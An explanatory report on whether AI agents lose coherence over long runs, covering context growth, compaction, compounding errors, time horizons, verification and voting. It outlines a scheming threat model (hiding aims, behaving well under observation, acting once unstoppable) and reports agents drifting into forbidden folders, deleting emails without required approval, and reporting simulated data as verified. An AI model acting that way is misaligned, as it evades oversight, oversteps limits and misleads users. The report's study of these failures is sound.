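# Do AI agents lose coherence over long runs, and does that limit the plans they can carry out?

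## How a long agent run works and how it can lose coherence

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web or sends messages until it declares the task finished or something stops it. Some agents now work for hours on one task without a person stepping in, and they can fail in ways that short tests do not show. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from their goal. If agents lose coherence the longer they work, that may limit the plans they can carry out.

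### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Most other agents work in much the same way. When a user asks for, say, a diagram in a project's documentation, ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model responds with a message and no tool call.

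Codex makes each of these requests self-contained, so at its two-hundredth call the model can use only what it learned in training and the text of that call.

Models read and write text as tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in a single call, including its own output. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that feeds it text, carries out its tool calls and manages the history. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete, which affects whether the limit is lasting. An agent run is one continuous attempt at a task by one running copy of a model, from the first instruction until the copy stops. A fresh copy that picks up the work from existing notes starts a new run.

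The context keeps growing because the scaffold appends something at every step. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests agents that explore images to work out a location, reports that the median input to Google's Gemini 3 Flash grew from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. If the first call reads *c* tokens and each step adds *a* more, call *n* reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*a*, and all *n* calls together read *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2. The context therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the total number of tokens read grows with the square of the number of steps. With the measured figures, the formula gives roughly 670,000 tokens for forty steps, close to the 649,000 that a median episode consumed. Providers can reuse computation from earlier calls, which lowers the cost but doesn't shorten the context. In the main evaluation, 93 episodes ended because a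 request exceeded the provider's size limit.

Work that takes hours produces far more text than that. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch, or trains a small language model within ten hours. A run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models' context windows hold. When the history nears the limit, most scaffolds use compaction. They ask the model to summarize the history and then continue from the summary alone, so the context no longer contains anything the summary left out.

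An agent can recover information that has left its context window if it saved that information in external state, meaning files, notes, code and databases outside the window that it can write to and read again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a Claude model that played Pokémon over thousands of game steps and kept tallies, maps and strategy notes in files. After each context reset, it read the notes and continued training sequences that lasted hours.

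### What coherence means, and what counts as long

In this report, an agent is coherent if it pursues one objective consistently from the start of a run to its end. Chen and colleagues define coherence similarly, as the agent's actions staying consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Decision theorists use the word differently, to mean preferences that do not contradict one another. An agent could have such preferences and still forget at step 300 what it tried at step 20.

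Agents also fail long tasks for reasons other than losing coherence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) sorts the failures of long-running agents into seven categories, one of which concerns the environment. For example, an agent may misread what is on the screen, a mistake it would also make on a short task.

A run can be long in calendar time or in number of steps. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager's approval, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The run lasts more than three weeks but includes only a few short bursts of work. The waiting exposes the agent to crashes, late messages and changed prices, but it adds almost nothing to the context. Researchers also call the coding runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents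 More Reliable* (2026) long, though they average about 30 steps, with some reaching 200. The strain on coherence comes mostly from the number of dependent steps and the amount of text they leave behind, so evidence from runs of 30 steps may not apply to runs of 3,000.

### How a run comes apart

The simplest way an agent can lose coherence is through execution errors that compound. It makes a mistake early on, later steps build on it, and the run ends far from where it should be. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a table of words, each with a number. Every turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was close to perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

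Step accuracy, the share of single steps that a model carries out correctly, fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant chance of error at each step does not fully explain the models' errors. Part of the reason for the fall is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the model's history and found that the more they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Both results come from models that answered without working through the problem first. Models that reason before they answer did not show self-conditioning, and they kept going for much longer.

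A related failure is looping, in which the agent's record of its past actions leads it to repeat them, even when they were mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, calls this observation anecdotal.

Context rot is the fall in a model's performance as its input gets longer, even when the input contains everything the model needs. It also appeared in the running-total task, where accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and offers two explanations. One is that the transformer, the design behind these models, relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs and the model's attention is spread more thinly as the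 input grows. The other is that training data contain more short sequences than long ones. A developer can change the training data much more easily than the architecture.

In goal drift, an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned objective, even though each step may be competent. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent told to change only certain files. The agent follows this instruction at first, then gradually starts editing files in forbidden folders.

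Compaction can remove a user's instructions. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was clearing out an inbox, and the user had told it to get approval before deleting anything. After compaction, the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the rule.

These failures can overlap, and an agent can loop because it has too much history or too little. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a loop rate of 29% over 300 tasks with its full history in context, and 57% when a rolling summary replaced the older part. This makes it hard to decide how much context to keep. Shortening it should reduce context rot and remove old mistakes, but could also remove the rules or the record of what the agent has already tried.

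### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure in this area is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

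In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. METR warns that it measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an AI spends on it, so it doesn't show how long an agent can work before it loses coherence. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A task that takes an engineer five hours might therefore be a fairly short run for an agent. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

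An agent's running time can also be mistaken for the length of the tasks it can complete. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that a Claude Sonnet model coded autonomously for more than 30 hours in internal tests. That figure is elapsed time. It comes without a success rate and does not establish that the model could reliably finish work that would take a person 30 hours.

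Still, the time horizon has some bearing on coherence, because METR does not count work that anyone could split up, such as a thousand one-hour maths problems, as one long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A model that succeeds at longer tasks of this kind must be keeping track of its earlier work somehow, in its context or in its files, but the time horizon does not measure how many steps it can do this for.

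### Why the question matters, and where people disagree

Some accounts of AI catastrophe depend on one agent sustaining a long plan. In a typical version, the agent hides its aim, behaves well under observation, gathers money and access over months, and acts once nobody can stop it. Researchers call this covert pursuit of a goal scheming. Arike and colleagues, citing Carlsmith's 2023 work, say scheming is substantially riskier if a model can coherently pursue a deceptive goal over a long time. If no run could stay coherent for more than a few days, the agent could carry out this plan only if there were some way to pass it from one run to the next.

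If losing coherence kept agents from carrying out long schemes, that would be only limited reassurance. An agent that can do serious damage in an afternoon doesn't need a long plan. The same weaknesses can also make an agent disobey instructions. The inbox agent deleted the emails because the prohibition had dropped out of its context, not because it was scheming.

Some people think the limit is lasting because every further step is another chance to go wrong, models perform worse with long contexts, and summaries lose information. On this view, a single run can carry out only a limited part of a plan. Others see an engineering gap that is closing, because agents can catch and repair their errors, scaffolds can keep important information in files, and each gain in step accuracy allows a longer run. Both sides can start from the same calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability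 *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p* to the power *t*. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually take this as bad news about long tasks, but it also implies that once *p* is high, a small improvement adds many steps to the length of run an agent can complete.

Not everyone sits squarely in one camp. Anthropic builds and sells remedies for the problem, yet expects that coherence over extended interactions will remain a central challenge even as models improve. The disagreement turns on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

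- Does the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, rise or fall as the task goes on?
- Does a longer context make an agent worse by itself, when it contains no mistakes and nothing is missing?
- What does compaction lose for good, and what can the agent recover from external state?
- Does an agent still pursue its original goal after a long run, especially when something in its surroundings pushes it towards another?
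- Do agents hold together in simulations of a whole year of work, and in real projects that last several days?
- If a single run does have a limit, would that stop a plan that many runs could carry out between them?

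## The case for a lasting limit: small errors add up

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He presented it in March 2023 at a public debate at NYU, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, and then posted it online. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), reproduces the posts.

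An autoregressive large language model (LLM) writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun pictures all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability *e* of taking the answer out of the smaller tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls as the answer gets longer. This is the usual calculation for an agent's steps, applied to tokens. It assumes that an answer never returns to the smaller tree after leaving it. LeCun wrote that training can reduce *e* but cannot eliminate this problem while the model writes token by token. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he called it "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

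An agent's chance of avoiding errors falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With 99% step accuracy, it completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error to 37%, but the agent would still almost never complete 10,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the approximation that the chance of success halves about every ln 2/*e* tokens, where *e* is the error rate per token. This is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%.

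Counting steps makes the argument harder to dismiss, because step accuracy already accounts for mistakes the model corrects within a step. If a model reasons incorrectly but fixes the error before it calls a tool, the step is still correct. The argument therefore concerns only mistakes that remain uncorrected when the step ends.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda names three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from a wrong step. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. By September 2025 he had added "assuming independence of errors" to the slide, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

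The argument can work without assuming a constant error rate or independent errors. Let *h*ₖ be the hazard rate at step *k*. The chance of *n* correct steps is then exactly (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ), however the errors depend on one another. If the hazard rate never drops below some positive floor *f*, this product is at most (1 − *f*)^*n*, which still shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. A hazard rate that rises during the run lowers the chance of success further.

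However, an average step accuracy of 99% doesn't show that there is such a floor. Suppose that half of all runs have a step accuracy of 100%, because the task suits the model, and the other half have 98%. The average is still 99%, but 57% of runs complete 100 steps and 50% complete 1,000, compared with 37% and 0.004% under the formula. The hazard rate falls towards zero as the less accurate runs fail, because most of the runs left are ones that never fail.

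The argument depends on the assumption that errors can't be corrected, and LeCun's own position on this is narrower than his slides suggest. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes on a talk that May, adding a planner or a chain of thought to an autoregressive model can solve the problem. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes systems in which a model generates many candidates and a second network picks the best, and he calls these "no longer pure LLMs". A coding agent that runs tests and discards failed attempts also does more than write one token after another, so the formula for a bare model isn't enough to establish how long the agent can work.

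LeCun is still sceptical of agents. In a 2026 interview reported by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 (*圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*), he argued that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions, and that tool calls and reflection add abilities from outside without changing how the model understands the world. He thought nobody could make LLMs reliable, and expected the need for a new approach to be obvious to everyone by early 2027. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he still considered LLMs a dead end in July 2026. These objections are broader than the 2023 formula, and they don't give a number of steps after which a run should fail.

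### Looking for the curve in agents

Shubhra Mittal, a Microsoft AI engineer who published as an independent researcher, looked for the compounding curve in agents' results in an August 2026 study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). Mittal gave nine models four kinds of synthetic task that needed between 2 and 32 dependent steps, and analyzed 10,664 attempts. In three of the tasks, the model processes a stream of operations to keep account balances, track one variable among distractors, or edit a short string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain of nodes by calling a tool on each node to find the next. A simulator checks every result exactly.

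Mittal compared three curve shapes for each of the 36 pairings of model and task. The first was geometric, which is LeCun's formula with the same accuracy at every step, the second dropped sharply at some critical length, and the third was a straight line. The geometric curve scored best in 28 pairings on a criterion that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. It could be the best of these three without step accuracy being constant.

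The decline was steepest on the tool-use task. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
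| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models were perfect at 2 steps, but none succeeded in more than a third of attempts at 16. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts for each model at each length, so small differences mean little. Some of the drops are too large to be chance, and they don't look like the geometric decline that constant step accuracy would produce. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, which would imply about 75% at 16 if its step accuracy were constant, but it got 13%. Such a sudden drop looks more like the result of a specific problem than of small errors accumulating at a steady rate. One possible problem is formatting. In 21% of trajectories across the study, a model produced a turn that the software could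 not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer tasks. A scaffold could catch many of these turns and ask the model to try again.

In the longer trajectories, mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, meaning that a new mistake becomes more likely as the run goes on, but the rate need not have risen. The decline is better evidence that errors persist, because agents in the study rarely recovered from a first error. If an early mistake makes every later answer wrong, the share of correct steps falls even when the chance of a new mistake stays the same. With a constant hazard rate of 5% per step and no recovery, 95% of runs would be correct at step 1 and 21% at step 30.

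Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success on the three streaming tasks fell by about 36% when models had their full history, by about 50% when the software shortened the history, and by 33% when a single prompt contained all the operations. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, in which case better handling of long contexts would not remove the limit. But shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, so that comparison changed more than the length of the context. Thirty-two short operations are also a poor test of what happens over the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long coding run.

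One of Mittal's headline results doesn't follow from the stated method. Mittal applies the geometric law to the mean step accuracy of 0.61 and projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. No other constant step accuracy fits either, since one that gave 42% at 8 steps would give about 0.002% at 100. Averaging a separate curve for each pairing of model and task could produce numbers like these, because the pairings that almost never fail would keep the average high, but the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. If that is what happened, the 24% at 100 steps comes mostly from pairings that hardly decline, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that collapse is a mathematical certainty.

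The choice of models limits what we can learn from the study about a lasting ceiling. None of the nine was near the frontier in August 2026, and eight lack the built-in reasoning phase that was associated with much longer runs in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. Mittal reports that step accuracy rises with model size but levels off well below 1. However, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of size was only 0.36 across six open models, which is too little evidence to locate a plateau. The study does show that older and smaller models fail quickly on long versions of tasks they could do when short.

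### A chain of 196 steps

Pai and Xian (2026) set a much longer task in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text. The procedure scrambles four large numbers over 64 rounds and is designed so that the result can't be guessed without doing every round. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order, pass the four numbers from one call to the next, and rotate their positions after each round. This takes 196 calls (two to set up, three per round and two to finish). A single wrong digit ruins the hash, and the intermediate values give no sign of the error.

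With one provider hosting the model, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes (62%) were correct. A step accuracy of 99% would predict 14% correct. If errors came at a constant rate, 62% would correspond to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. These figures exclude 71 sessions with the same provider that never produced a hash, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the session was an aborted development run. Counting all 105 sessions, the success rate is 20% and the implied step accuracy is about 99.2%. With a second provider, only 2 of 73 sessions produced a hash, and both hashes were wrong. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional.

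The failures support both sides. In the runs that ended in a wrong hash, the tools were never at fault. The model typically put a number in the wrong position or skipped a call, and the error then corrupted every later round, as LeCun's formula assumes. But in seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. An error that recurs at the same place is neither independent nor equally likely at every step, and a scaffold that tracked the round number could prevent it.

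Success also depended on whether the software fed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. The model could get through all 196 calls with that reasoning but usually failed within the first 12 to 24 without it. Pai and Xian conclude that the barrier is "not fundamental once the context is managed".

They then replaced the exact tools with more copies of the same model and took the majority of three answers for each calculation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic mistakes, but neither voting nor perfect arithmetic could rescue a run in which the main copy had already lost track of its numbers. Keeping track of the numbers was harder than the arithmetic, and no second copy checked that work.

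The model is modest in size, activating only about 5.5 billion parameters per token. It completed a chain twelve times as long as the one on which all nine of Mittal's models had mostly failed. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows at least that language models do not always collapse within 16 steps.

### What the view needs to be right

For the limit to last, step accuracy has to stay below 1 and errors have to go uncorrected.

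Taken literally, the claim that a model's per-step accuracy is below 1 is almost impossible to disprove. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Over 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Yet if its true error rate were 0.04% per step, it would still have about a 4% chance of completing 8,000 steps without an error, and only a 2% chance of completing 10,000.

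Whether small errors impose a lasting limit depends on how low the error rate can go. If it can't go below 1% per step, the chance of success drops to one half after 69 steps. With a floor of 0.01%, that takes about 6,900 steps. Neither Mittal nor Pai and Xian establish a minimum error rate for future models. Serval also measured how often Qwen3 models of different sizes failed to recognise a repeated record, or wrongly flagged a new one, late in the ledger. The hazard rate was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for the 14-billion and about 0.05% for the 32-billion. These rates show no sign of levelling off as model size increases, though the last figure rests on two errors.

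The evidence that errors go uncorrected is stronger, at least when the model works alone. In another test, Serval changed one of Qwen3-8B's own earlier answers so that its count was ten too high. The correct counts before it were still in the context, so the model could have caught the error, but in all 20 runs it continued from the wrong number. When the software supplied the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

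The case for a lasting limit is therefore strongest for work where mistakes give no warning. Pai and Xian give the example of closing a set of accounts, where one miscopied value can corrupt the outcome without anyone noticing. A programming agent has an advantage because it can learn from a failed test that something is wrong while there is still time to fix it.

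## The case for a temporary gap: errors can be caught and error rates keep falling

The formula behind LeCun's argument can also support optimism. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the horizon *H*, the number of steps an agent can complete without an error at a chosen success rate *s*. On the same assumptions as before, a step accuracy of *p* gives

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step run half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step run at the same rate. The second agent can handle runs ten times as long, though it would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps.

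Doubling the horizon means roughly halving the error rate. An agent needs a step accuracy of 98.9% for a horizon of 64 steps, 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before. Sinha and colleagues conclude that scores on short tasks can seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. The next doubling is no easier, though, because going from 99.5% to 99.7% still means eliminating about half of the remaining errors. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. With 99.9% step accuracy, an agent that has to succeed 99% of the time has a horizon of only 10 steps.

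### Why accuracy falls during a run

Sinha and colleagues supplied all the facts and the whole plan in their running-total task so that it would test only whether a model can carry out a plan. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer immediately. Larger models lasted longer in both families, even though all but the smallest in each were near-perfect on the first turn. The best model, Qwen3-32B, usually made a mistake within 15 turns.

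Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to separate context rot, the decline caused by a longer history, from self-conditioning, the decline caused by errors in that history. Three much larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so greater size largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns. Self-conditioning remained, and these models did worse the more errors the history contained. One explanation Sinha and colleagues offer is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

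Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer avoided self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. They also suggest that the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models to check their earlier totals was much less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking then used up their context windows, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made new arithmetic mistakes while they checked.

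Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed at most six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors came at a constant rate, it made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions. However, the models added each list in a single answer, without the unexpected results that a run of 2,176 tool calls could return. Because a model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which are harder to parallelize. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again made much longer chains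 possible.

Self-conditioning may also affect agents in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues estimated from annotated failures on three agent benchmarks that the agent was repeating or building on its own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of repeated runs by the same models on the same tasks. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

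In October 2026, Serval found that a model's accuracy declines more on some tasks than on others. Although Qwen3-8B never lost count in the ledger test, its error rate in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the second 200. The extra errors came from records it had seen at least 150 steps before and from new records it mistook for repeats. It got no worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A scaffold could prevent both kinds of error by keeping a searchable list of past records outside the model.

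Newer reasoning models still do worse on some longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for 3D worlds, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of tasks fell to about a fifth of its short-task level when the task had 13 stages. The score still fell when the model worked through OpenAI's Codex agent, but by much less. The scaffold made a large difference even with a frontier model, as the engineering view would predict.

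### Catching an error and trying again

An agent can make errors and still finish if it catches them in time. Suppose that each attempt at a step is wrong with probability *e*, and that a check catches a share *d* of the wrong attempts before the agent moves on. The attempt is right with probability 1 − *e*, wrong without anyone noticing with probability *e*(1 − *d*), and wrong but caught with probability *ed*. If the check catches it, the agent tries again with the same chances. Adding up the possible numbers of retries gives the probability that a step ends in an uncaught error:

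*e*(1 − *d*) × (1 + *ed* + (*ed*)² + …) = *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*)

With an error rate of 1% per attempt, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.6% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.10% | 36% | 687 steps |
| 99% | 0.010% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.0010% | 99% | about 69,000 steps |

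An agent that is right 99% of the time can therefore complete 1,000 steps reliably without any improvement in the model, as long as the check is good enough. With retries, the agent needs only about 1.01 attempts per step on average. Even if the check also rejected a tenth of correct attempts, the agent would make only about 12% more attempts than there are steps, and would still complete 1,000 steps 89% of the time.

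The calculation assumes that the check catches an error before later steps build on it. Wang and colleagues model what happens when it doesn't, using illustrative rather than measured numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never recovers from contamination, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, about 60% do. In this model, slow recovery only postpones failure, since even with that 25% chance of recovery, about 1% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

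A retry also has to be a fresh start, which is harder to arrange outside a test environment. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may pay the supplier twice. Wang and colleagues cite the LIMBO benchmark, in which frontier models duplicated an action that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered to them again, in 56–74% of episodes. Ordinary software has long attached a unique key to each action so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate. Adding these keys cut the rate from 28% to 4%.

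The hardest part is achieving a high catch rate. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They also discuss an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are harder for the model itself to find. If that is right, a falling catch rate could offset part of the gain from better step accuracy. For example, a model whose error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while its catch rate fell from 99% to 90% would have the same rate of uncaught errors as before.

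Errors may also be harder to find in long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models could judge each step in the records of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. If models catch a smaller share of errors in longer records, that would undo some of the benefit in the table. The drop may not be permanent, because one version of Google's Gemini declined substantially with its thinking mode off but stayed relatively stable with it on.

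Checks work better when they don't depend on the agent's own record. Serval added irrelevant text before each ledger entry, which made Qwen3-8B lose count in 15 of 20 runs. When the software also supplied the correct count before every message, the model never lost count. But the software could do this only because it already had the right answer. Test suites provide a similar check for code, but nobody has an equivalent for whether a business strategy is sound.

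### A million steps by voting

Comparing answers from several copies of a model can sometimes catch errors, even when the right answer isn't known. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

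They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a built-in reasoning phase, and made a new call for every move. Each call received the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It threw away answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were often signs that the model had become confused. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

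The reason this works is that errors rarely win a vote. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability *p*, and that, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. If the winner has to be *k* votes ahead, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With an error rate of 0.1%, about what gpt-4.1-mini achieved in its shorter answers, using a single answer per move would have almost no chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

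Meyerson and colleagues' method requires steps small enough that the correct answer is likelier than any wrong one, and it needs exponentially more computation as more steps go into each vote. The software also has to recognise when two answers agree, which in this experiment meant an exact match. Agreement is easy to recognise when the answer is the position of some disks, but much harder when it is a computer program, because two correct programs can look completely different. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples improved results by only 2 percentage points on a programming benchmark and half a point on one for calling software functions. It also notes that when a model is wrong more than half the time on a problem, a majority vote makes the result worse.

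Voting also requires the copies to make different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two separate runs of gpt-4.1-mini never both failed on the same move. But in the full puzzle, some moves had unusually high error rates, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If one move in 100,000 led every copy to the same wrong answer, a million-move run would almost certainly fail, however many votes the software collected. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that copies of language models can agree on a wrong answer because they learned from the same data or influenced one another.

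Voting helped much less on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, improving Gemma3-12B only slightly. One likely reason is that all the copies of the model worked from the same growing history, including its mistakes. In Meyerson and colleagues' million-step system, each call received only the current position and worked on a single move, so the system avoided self-conditioning and context rot.

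That also limits what the result shows about coherence. The process consisted of over a million very short runs, with ordinary software storing the state between them, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real problems can be broken into such small steps, and how to handle work in which a model has to come up with the plan. Their result disproves the claim that a process built from unreliable language models must fail after a few hundred steps, but it does not show that one agent could have kept track of the whole puzzle.

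### How failed runs could have been saved

Agents often have the information they need to catch an error but don't use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. They had Claude read each run in full and record where the first error that led to the failure occurred, what evidence contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In the larger of their two collections, half of these errors occurred within the first 18% of the run.

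In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or check flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error, usually because the agents changed their next steps but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

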